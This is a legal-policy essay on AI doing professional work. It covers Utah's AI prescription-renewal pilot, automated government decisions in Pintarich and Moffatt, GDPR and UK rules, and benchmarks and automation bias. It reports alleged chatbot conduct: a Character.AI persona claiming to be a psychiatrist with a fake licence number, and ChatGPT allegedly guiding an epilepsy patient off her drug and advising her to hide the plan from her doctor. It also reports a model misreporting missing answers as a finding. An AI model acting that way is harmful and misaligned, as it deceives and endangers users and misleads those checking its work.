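### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Utah has moved in the opposite direction. A 2024 law lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend state rules temporarily so that companies can test AI products. In October 2025 the office signed a contract with the health technology company Doctronic, published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The contract was to run for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. The service opened in January 2026.

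Doctronic's AI may renew a licensed provider's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The original list of about 190 drugs included blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and contraceptives, but also blood thinners.

The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label, and the system checks a national database for a more recent prescription. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and whether the drug is working. If it finds no problem, it approves the renewal. It must pass complicated cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any time.

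Human review decreases in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each renewal afterward.
3. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, arguing that every refill requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making" (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, had already told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability". The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

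The argument resembles the Dutch dispute over nurse prescribing, in which each side described the work in the way that suited its claim. Doctronic uses both descriptions in one proposal. It calls refills "repetitive administrative tasks" when explaining why a machine may do them, and promises to mirror a doctor's "clinical decision-making process" when explaining why this is safe. Utah didn't have to choose between the descriptions because it only agreed not to enforce the licensing rules temporarily. It never declared that renewing prescriptions had stopped being medical practice, as the *Lola* remark would suggest.

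### What the first five months showed

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results for the first five months, all from the first phase. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The table converts the percentages into numbers per 1,000 requests, assuming they apply to all cases in each group.

| Result | Requests |
|---|---:|
| AI would renew, and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
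| AI would renew; the first doctor wanted more information, but a second approved | 43 |
| AI would renew, but neither doctor approved | 22 |
| AI would not renew, and a doctor agreed | 193 |
| AI would not renew, and a doctor thought it too cautious | 87 |

The 22 renewals that neither doctor approved matter most for safety. In the first phase a doctor can stop them, but in the third, most would go straight to the pharmacy. Not all would do harm, since the doctors may only have wanted another answer from the patient. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases in the last row. That would help those patients, but the system would also approve more of the doubtful cases unless it got better at telling the cases apart.

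The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent review. Agreement with doctors also doesn't show whether patients stayed well. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit. The absence of serious incidents among a few hundred people is only mildly reassuring. If none of 250 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%, which statisticians estimate by dividing three by the number of patients.

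In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), the physician Eric Bressman says he thinks the state should have demanded data on refills before the launch. He has a point, because the study in Doctronic's proposal was about diagnosing urgent-care patients. But the first phase was a reasonable way to collect the missing data, since a doctor had to approve each prescription before it went out.

Meanwhile, Utah has approved more pilots. In one, Nolla Health's software can issue *first* prescriptions for acne creams, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A doctor approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the software issues them, and checks those for the next 500 daily, after they are issued. The software can choose only from treatments that people have already approved, and it doesn't treat severe acne.

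### Who answers for a bad renewal

Utah's licensing division promised not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice over the renewals. It also promised not to discipline the company's doctors merely for being the named prescriber, if they have no direct contact with the patient or another provider. After the first phase, a prescription can therefore carry the name of a doctor who hasn't yet looked at the request and won't be disciplined for that, though the pharmacist will know that the prescription came from an AI system.

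Injured patients keep all their legal remedies, and Doctronic must cover claims against the two state agencies. The company says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. But law professor Michelle Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts haven't worked out who is liable for AI errors in medicine, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". A court could hold the system to the standard of a careful doctor, or treat it as a product and ask whether it was defective.

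The AI has no licence to lose, but the state can cancel the agreement at any time and for any reason. That is a quicker sanction than most doctors face, and it would stop every renewal at once.

But Utah can't waive federal law. The section 520 exemption requires a professional to receive the software's recommendation, so the AI can hardly qualify once patients get drugs without a doctor seeing its recommendation first. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Doctronic considers its AI part of medical practice, which the states regulate, and wouldn't say whether it had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA said it had authorised no AI chatbots, and has signalled a hands-off approach.

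OpenAI takes nearly the opposite position in the Nippon Life case, where it calls ChatGPT a tool that cannot practise a profession. Each company benefits from its own description, since Doctronic has a state waiver and no announced federal approval, while OpenAI has neither a licence nor a waiver.

### Claiming to be a doctor and doing a doctor's work

Licensing laws can cover both pretending to be a doctor and doing a doctor's work, and chatbots have led to lawsuits over both. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users create chatbot characters and talk to them. According to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI developer, alleging chatbots claimed to be medical professionals* (2026), a state investigator found a character called Emilie, described as a "doctor of psychiatry", and told it he felt sad and empty. The state alleges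 that Emilie offered to schedule an assessment, said it could prescribe medication, and gave an invalid Pennsylvania licence number.

The state relies on its ordinary Medical Practice Act, which forbids "any person" without a licence to practise medicine or attempt to offer to do so. The word "person" may cause less trouble here than it did for DABUS, because the state is suing a company. But Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* notes that a user created Emilie, so Character Technologies can argue that the false claim wasn't its own. The service hosts over 18 million characters, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026). Checking every one by hand would be impractical, but blocking invented licence numbers ought to be easier.

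Pennsylvania's state government wants a preliminary injunction to stop the bots from posing as licensed professionals. No ruling on the allegations seems to have been reported by early December 2026. California has dealt with titles more directly through AB 489, which since January 2026 has banned AI products from using terms that imply a health care licence.

A ban on titles wouldn't address the conduct alleged in a lawsuit that Bowen Wan's parents filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 27 October 2026. Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, died in February. She had controlled her epilepsy with the drug lamotrigine, but after Amazon cut her job, she worried that it would affect her speech in interviews. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a day-by-day plan to reduce her dose from 400 mg to zero in about 25 days, without any doctor's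 approval. They also allege that it advised her to hide the plan at a medical appointment in January and supported her refusal to take a blood test.

凤凰网's *华人女工程师停用癫痫药后死亡 家属起诉OpenAI称ChatGPT指导减药* (2026) reports that the medical examiner attributed the engineer's death to epilepsy, and that her blood contained a fifth of the therapeutic level of her epilepsy drug. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, her parents say ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence. No court has tested their claims.

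The schedule itself is probably the least important part of the case. The drug's US labelling recommends reducing the dose over at least two weeks, so 25 days isn't obviously too fast for a patient whose doctor has decided to stop the drug. Deciding whether Wan should stop it at all, and how to respond to warning signs, required clinical judgment. Chat records reportedly show that she expressed concern about the reduction at least 158 times, and that ChatGPT explained her confusion and memory gaps as her brain readjusting. If that is accurate, the chatbot was interpreting her symptoms as well as calculating a schedule.

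Her parents could win their case without the licensing argument, because they have also sued for negligence, defective design and wrongful death. The licensing claim could still help them argue that ChatGPT should have met a doctor's standard of care. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports a similar accusation from a pastor who had a massive pulmonary embolism and says ChatGPT's advice caused him to delay getting care. Rulings in these cases would show whether a company can practise medicine through a chatbot that never claims to be a doctor.

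### Safety and access

Alan Smith, the family doctor who heads Utah's medical board, uses blood thinners to illustrate the safety concern. A patient who was well six months ago may have developed a stomach ulcer since then, and the same tablets could now cause dangerous bleeding. Doctronic's system asks about recent illnesses, but a patient may not know about the ulcer or think it worth mentioning. A doctor might notice that the patient looks pale or order a blood test.

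The comparison is a little unfair, however, because many patients don't see a doctor when they renew a prescription. Doctronic says clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient. An AI that asks every patient about side effects and interactions could be more careful than a busy clinic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) raises a similar issue. It considers whether the pilot should require access to patients' health records by looking at what information clinicians normally have when they renew prescriptions.

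All but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care doctors in at least some areas. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, says that failing to take prescribed medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulties in getting the prescription. Automated renewals couldn't prevent all of the 37,500 deaths a year that these figures would imply, because the difficulties he counts include being unable to afford the drug.

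Better evidence would come from comparing missed doses, hospital visits and deaths after AI renewals with those after ordinary ones. Until someone does this, the amount of review should depend on how much harm a wrong renewal could do before anyone noticed. Checking a sample afterward seems enough for an acne cream, but it is too little for a blood thinner on a 30-day prescription, because the patient could finish the tablets before the monthly review. Doctors should continue to approve blood thinner renewals in advance, and they would have more time to do so if software handled the creams.

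## Official decisions: whether a computer's answer counts as a decision

Government agencies use computers to calculate debts, write letters and sometimes decide claims. People who receive an official letter usually assume that the agency has decided what it says. The law offers them some protection, because officials often can't reopen a final decision and the person affected can ask a court to review it. But both rules apply only if there is a decision, and Australian judges have disagreed about whether a computer-generated letter counts as one.

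### The tax office's letter

Three appeal judges of the Federal Court of Australia heard the dispute in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich had filed several years of tax returns late. In November 2014 he owed A$1,156,787.72, including about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel all the interest.

Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, handled the request and spoke to Pintarich by phone. According to Celantano's note, Pintarich had to pay the tax in full "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February, it would "all be over and done with". He asked for this in writing so he could take it to his bank.

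Celantano typed some details into a template, and a computer system produced the letter. He didn't read it before it went out. The office agreed in the letter to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this as a "payout figure" that included interest up to that date. The figure was only about $17,000 more than the tax alone. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money and paid on time.

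In May 2015 the office refused to cancel most of the interest and asked for another $344,604.90. It later told Pintarich that it had issued the letter in error, and in 2016 it cancelled part of the interest. Pintarich asked the court to set aside the 2016 decision. He argued that in December 2014 the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and could not use it again.

Judges Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with Pintarich that, on a natural reading of the letter, the payment would clear both the tax and the interest. They still ruled against him, because a decision to cancel interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as some outward expression of it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He believed he couldn't cancel more than $75,000, although his authority had no limit.

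This is an origin test because the result depends on whether a human mind produced what was in the letter. The judges took it from *Semunigus* (1999), a refugee case in which new submissions arrived after a tribunal member had signed a decision and handed it to staff. The parties disputed whether the decision had become final, but nobody doubted that the member had made up his mind. Moshinsky and Derrington acknowledged this difference between the cases but thought the definition captured what decisions generally involve. They accepted that the outcome might seem unfair, and considered such a mismatch "unlikely to arise very often".

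The judges could have ruled on a narrower ground. The statute allowed the office to cancel this kind of interest only if it was satisfied of certain things, for example that special circumstances made cancellation fair. Nothing suggested that Celantano had been satisfied of any of them. The judges found it unnecessary to consider this ground, which would have limited the ruling to powers that depend on an official's state of mind.

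### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr read the letter the same way and would have held the tax office to it. He objected that *Semunigus* described what decisions usually involve, in a case where nobody disputed that thinking had taken place. In *Polo Enterprises* (2015), another court had found a decision without any such thinking. It held that a council, by approving one beach polo tournament, had also refused a rival's application for the same beach on the same day.

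A decision doesn't have to match what the official intended either. A court order is still a decision even if it fails to express what the judge meant, though the judge may be able to correct it. Kerr compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake, and signs and sends it without checking. He saw no difference between a mistake introduced that way and one introduced by a template.

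Kerr would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether people generally would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest and was doing his job. By contrast, a tax demand from a dog catcher would not count even as an apparent decision.

He also found the tax office's position artificial. The office stood by the part of the letter that gave Pintarich until the end of January to pay, while disowning the part about interest. If agencies could do this, people could not rely on official letters, and neither could a bank that lent money because of one.

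Finally, Kerr argued that "the legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static". Several Australian departments were already using automated systems for bulk decisions, and people became involved only if somebody asked for a review. He therefore doubted that cases like this one would stay rare.

Kerr's best point is the comparison with dictation, because the majority's reasoning would seem to let an agency disown a typist's mistake too. He is less convincing when he treats the payment date and the interest as a single matter, since they are separate in Celantano's notes of both phone calls. The three further statements that the tax office pointed to prove little. Each showed interest still building up, but they were all sent before Pintarich paid, and on his reading the office would cancel the interest only once he did.

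Kerr's approach also wouldn't have bound the tax office to every mistake. Australian law sometimes lets an agency treat a decision with a serious legal error as void and decide again. The office chose not to argue this. If it had, the court would have had to consider how serious the mistake was instead of what Celantano had been thinking.

### Whom the mental-process test protected

A rule that a person must think about each case normally protects the public from officials who leave everything to a formula, but in *Pintarich* it protected the agency. The tax office was not bound by its letter because the officer who sent it hadn't considered the interest charge or read the letter. The evidence about his thinking came mainly from him and the office's files, which an outsider can't easily contradict.

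The test would have worked differently if the letter had contained bad news. If a computer refused someone's claim, they could argue that no person had refused it, so the agency still had to consider it. But they might also have no decision to challenge in court. The majority accepted that its definition might not suit every legal issue, so a later court could still agree to review an automated refusal.

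### What Australia has changed since

Parliament can avoid the problem by declaring that a computer's output is a decision, as it did for business names in 2011. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, now sets out a general approach in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026). Under this approach, a system that makes decisions under a statute needs express authority in legislation, and the statute must name someone with ultimate responsibility, such as the minister or the head of the department. The law then treats the system's decision as that person's.

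Under such a provision, the tax office could not have argued that nobody had made a decision. But naming an official doesn't help much if nobody can correct the result. In Australia's aged care system, a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool scores older people's needs. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that assessors can't change results they judge clinically inappropriate. The ombudsman found the system's administration unreasonable. Yesil's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that in November a Senate committee called for legislation to let assessors override the tool. The government expects to introduce a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

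Broader reform has been slow. In 2023 a royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* records that the government consulted on one from November 2024 to January 2025. No such framework seems to have become law by early December 2026. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, a private member's bill, would require human oversight of high-risk decisions, with a power to override them, and a right to fast review.

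By contrast, Barlow reports in *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented expansion of automated government decision-making* that a government bill on disability support would permit automation even where the law requires an evaluative judgment or a state of mind. The bill would remove the obstacle in *Pintarich*, but only by treating a program as if it had formed the view that Celantano never formed.

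From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies if a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Neely (2026) notes in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* that having a person review the output doesn't remove this duty.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline also tried to disown what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. While Moffatt was looking for flights from Vancouver to Toronto, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The page it linked to correctly stated that the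 airline didn't accept claims after travel. Moffatt paid full price for flights both ways, and Air Canada refused a refund.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. He also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

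Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the information was misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 and would have paid $979.48 at the bereavement rate, so the damages were $650.88. This was compensation for careless information, but the amount was the same as if Rivers had enforced the chatbot's offer.

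The ruling has little authority. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. But Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls its main point an incremental step from earlier law, which already held people liable for automated tools they had programmed in advance.

### Why the two cases came out differently

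Moffatt didn't need to prove that anyone at Air Canada had decided anything, because a private law claim generally depends on what a business communicated and whether the customer reasonably relied on it. Pintarich had asked for judicial review, so his case depended on whether an official had exercised a statutory power.

There is good reason to treat officials and companies somewhat differently. An airline that gives a discount by mistake loses its own money, while a tax official who cancels a debt gives up public money and may do so only as the statute allows. Courts are therefore wary of letting an official's mistaken statement bind the government. This argument is weaker when the official had the power to do what the letter promised, as Celantano did.

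At the appeal hearing, the judges asked whether Pintarich wanted to argue that the letter was a binding contract, or that the tax office could not go back on it after he had relied on it. He did, but all three judges held that it was too late to raise these arguments, because the office might have brought different evidence at trial if he had raised them then. Kerr thought the new arguments had potential merit.

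Even then, Pintarich might have struggled to prove a loss. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, but Pintarich used his loan mostly to pay tax he owed anyway, so he would have needed to show that borrowing had left him worse off.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

European law starts from the opposite concern. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions that no human has made. It applies to companies as well as public bodies, and has three conditions:

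1. There is a decision.
2. The decision is "based solely on automated processing", which includes profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate someone.
3. The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their view, and contest the result.

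Under *Pintarich*, the absence of human thought can mean that there is no decision, whereas under Article 22 it is the reason for protecting the person. The European rule works only because a computer's output can count as a decision. The EU's Court of Justice extended that idea considerably in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment.

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores for how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

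The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. They left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

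This closes the gap, but it makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on how lenders use its scores. Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks. Suppose that one bank refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores, and another refuses 600. The same score is probably a decision at the first bank but may not be at the second, and the Court gave no percentage as a threshold. More accurate scoring could also bring more scores under Article 22, because lenders have more reason to follow a score that is usually right.

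### Britain's meaningful human involvement

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The new rules came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

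The Act also generally allows organisations to make significant decisions by computer if they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that the change removes an existing right for every decision that doesn't involve sensitive data.

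The answer then depends on the meaning of "meaningful", which the Act doesn't define. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator, published draft guidance in March 2026. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's summary, the human must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to override it. Approving a recommendation automatically isn't enough. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many employers described their recruitment software as only supporting decisions, when often no person was meaningfully involved.

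Ministers can also decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful human involvement, so a future government could lower the standard. The Act already uses a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision doesn't count as entirely automated if an official has that opportunity but never uses it. Similarly, US medical software can stay exempt from device regulation if a doctor could check its reasons but doesn't.

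### One loan refusal under each rule

Suppose Maria asks a public lending agency for a loan to repair her roof. A separate company gives her a low credit score, and the agency's software drafts a refusal. In the first version, an official reads her file and agrees with the refusal. In the second, an official clicks "approve" on the draft after two seconds. In the third, the software sends the letter automatically. The table assumes that each rule applies to the agency and that no sensitive data is involved.

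| Rule | Official reads the file | Official clicks approve | No official |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pintarich* majority | Decision | Doubtful | No decision, unless a statute says otherwise |
| Kerr's dissent | Decision | Decision | Probably a decision |
| *Moffatt* | Agency answers for careless misinformation | Same | Same |
| GDPR Article 22 | Refusal isn't solely automated, but the score may be | Probably solely automated | Solely automated, so it needs an exception |
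| UK Act | Outside the rules if the official could really disagree | Probably automated, so safeguards apply | Automated, so safeguards apply |

The hardest case is the official who clicks, because the majority in *Pintarich* didn't specify how much thought a decision requires. A click might show that the official had concluded Maria should not get the loan, but the trial judge in *Pintarich* had wanted some deliberation or analysis.

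Maria couldn't use *Moffatt* to get a loan, because a refusal isn't misinformation. The case would matter if the letter had wrongly said the agency had approved the loan and she had then paid a builder a deposit. She could then ask for compensation under *Moffatt* in all three versions, whereas under *Pintarich* the agency might say that no one had approved anything.

Under the SCHUFA judgment, Maria may have rights against the credit company even if the official reads her file carefully. If the agency nearly always refuses people with low scores, the score itself counts as a decision, and she can ask the company for meaningful information about how it produced the score. British courts don't have to follow that judgment, which came after Brexit, though the Act's reference to profiling supports a similar reading.

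If no official is involved, Maria may end up in much the same position in the EU and Britain. An EU lender must first establish an exception, such as by showing that automation is necessary for the loan contract, while a British lender usually needn't. If the EU lender does so, Maria has the same basic remedy as in Britain, which is to ask for a person to look at her case after an automated refusal.

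A regulator would still have to distinguish officials who read the case from those who just accept the software's answer. The rate of agreement with the software isn't enough to do this, because a careful official will also agree with an accurate score most of the time, and reviewers often defer to machines without meaning to. The regulator would learn more by checking whether the official had seen anything beyond the score, had time to read it, and could approve a loan against the software's advice without asking a manager.

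## How well machines do professional work and how well people check them

Many rules about professional judgment depend on two factual beliefs. The first is that machines can't exercise judgment. The *Lola* remark depends on this belief, because if machines could exercise judgment, their ability to do a task wouldn't show that the task takes none. The second is that people who review a computer's output will notice when it is wrong. Laws that make a doctor or an official review such output depend on this belief. Researchers have tested both beliefs, and both look weaker than the rules require.

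Lawyers often state the first belief with confidence. Runyon (2026) writes in *Honing legal judgment* that AI excels at producing documents and recognising patterns, but that exercising independent judgment "remains uniquely human". If this is a definition, no experiment could refute it, but experiments can show whether experienced professionals accept a machine's work as good and where that work falls short.

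### Sample tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI's test *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with professionals on realistic work. Experts in 44 occupations, including law and nursing, turned pieces of their own work into tasks. Each came with the necessary files and took an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the human's finished product with a model's, both unlabeled. They judged the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the human in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI.

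The percentages count every lost comparison the same, whether the model's memo was slightly dull or its advice was disastrous, so they are not pass rates. The experts also agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so some of the result reflects taste.

The tasks leave out much of what a professional does. Each prompt supplied the full context, and Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that needed extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people. Nobody had to interview a client or discover that an important document was missing, and mistakes carried no risk of a lawsuit. The models did worse when the prompts contained less context.

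Other tests give very different scores. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include multi-hour tasks in corporate law, banking and consulting. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers 11 fields, including law, and its tasks are meant to be at the limit of what models can do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI gave models some of its own work and marked the results as it would an employee's.

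| Test | Best score | What it measures |
|---|---:|---|
| GDPval, October 2025 | 47.6% | Comparisons in which experts rated the model's work at least as good as a professional's |
| GDPval, April 2026 | 84.9% | The same |
| APEX-Agents, September 2026 | 75.5% | Performance on multi-hour tasks in law, banking and consulting |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 65% | Share of the criteria for staff work that the models met |
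| GDPx, November 2026 | 12% | Performance on very hard specialist tasks |

A court applying a capability test could find support in this evidence for almost any answer. Epoch's result is the most useful for professional work because it uses an employer's actual standard, although Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it covers only six models and 11 tasks. Meeting 65% of the criteria wasn't enough, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

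One of the failures was a lapse of judgment in the ordinary sense. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models and again found that none met the employee standard.

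Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Its test therefore keeps only the tasks that machines still fail, as a capability test does, so a low score partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks.

A new model can also be worse than an old one. The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an adapted version of GDPval. The test uses a chess-style rating scale, on which that gap means the newer model would win about 44 of every 100 comparisons between the two. A court that tested only the latest product might wrongly conclude that machines had lost the ability to do some work, even though the older model still existed.

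### Legal work with and without AI

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues gave 127 law students six legal tasks, such as drafting a letter or analysing a complaint. Students did some tasks unaided and others with one of two AI tools. Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports that the tools raised productivity by about 30% to over 100%, depending on the task. The experiment is good evidence that people can work well with machines, at least when they are students and somebody else has defined the task. One of the tools, a general model without a legal database, also led to more invented material.

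Nyarko and colleagues (2025) collected answers to the kind of questions that students ask about contract law. According to Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026), law professors preferred a language model's answers to those of other professors. But a student's question usually contains all the relevant facts, whereas a client may leave out the most important one, and part of a lawyer's skill is knowing what to ask.

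### Models in place of judges

Posner and Saran have tested language models with two experiments that other researchers first ran on US federal judges. In *Judge AI*, the task was an appeal against a war crimes conviction. Some participants read a precedent that supported the conviction, and others read one that favored reversing it. The defendant was either remorseful or openly contemptuous of the tribunal, a difference that shouldn't have affected the legal question.

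GPT-4o decided the appeal 100 times. When the precedent supported convicting a remorseful defendant, the model upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only 40% of the judges did. Precedent had no significant effect on the 31 judges overall, but sympathy for the defendant did. The model behaved more like the 91 law students who had taken part in an earlier version of the experiment.

The experiment in *Silicon Formalism* uses a more ordinary case. A car accident has left a passenger with $750,000 in losses such as pain and scarring. Nebraska law would give her all of it, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge must decide which state's law applies. A Wyoming judge must use the law of the place where the accident happened, while a South Dakota judge must use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the designers took to mean the state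 where both people lived.

GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the 61 judges gave it 52% of the time, about the same as chance.

Some of the judges' supposed errors in the other 48% of cases may have been uses of the discretion that people usually mean by judgment. The judges chose Kansas law, with its cap, in 31% of cases, although it was the expected answer in 46%. They avoided the cap more often under South Dakota's flexible standard than under Wyoming's fixed rule. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges may have found it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation, and also doubt that South Dakota's standard always requires the answer the designers expected.

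The experiment scored every departure from the expected answer as a mistake, so it can't show whether GPT-5 has this discretion. It does show that a machine can apply a legal test to a complicated file more consistently than experienced judges do. A rule that reserves such work for people because only they can do it reliably would be hard to defend.

The models also had an easier job than a trial judge. An earlier judge had already found the facts, so the models didn't have to decide whether a witness was lying, and lawyers for both sides had identified the issue and supplied the authorities. The 200 runs of GPT-5 are repeated answers from one decision-maker, so they are little evidence of how other models would behave, although Gemini 3 Pro also gave the expected answer every time.

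### Fifty calculations in physics

Physicists don't need a licence, but their work shows clearly how capable machines now are, because many of the answers are definitely right or wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. Without internet access, it got 46 right.

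Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, which a physicist would solve by adapting known methods. The test does not cover building a theory, deciding which question to ask of it, or turning that question into a calculation. A lawyer does something similar when turning a client's grievance into a claim for breach of contract. Still, until recently only a few specialists could do many of these calculations, and a profession could easily have described that expertise as judgment.

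These studies suggest that machines can match professionals on much of the work that begins with a complete file and ends with a document. They provide much less evidence about work with a client who doesn't know what is relevant. Mollick (2026) observes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining weaknesses are getting harder to describe, because they are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations. This makes reviewing harder, since reviewers notice a misspelled name much more easily than a mistake underlying a sensible-looking plan.

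### Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast X-rays and rate how suspicious each one looked on a standard scale. Each X-ray came with a rating presented as an AI system's, but the researchers had chosen these ratings and deliberately made 12 of them wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

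| Radiologists' experience | AI rating correct | AI rating wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of doctors was wrong more often than right when the AI was wrong. These doctors could see the whole image and were free to disagree with the AI. The FDA's exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review looks rather optimistic, since a doctor who can check the software may still miss its mistakes.

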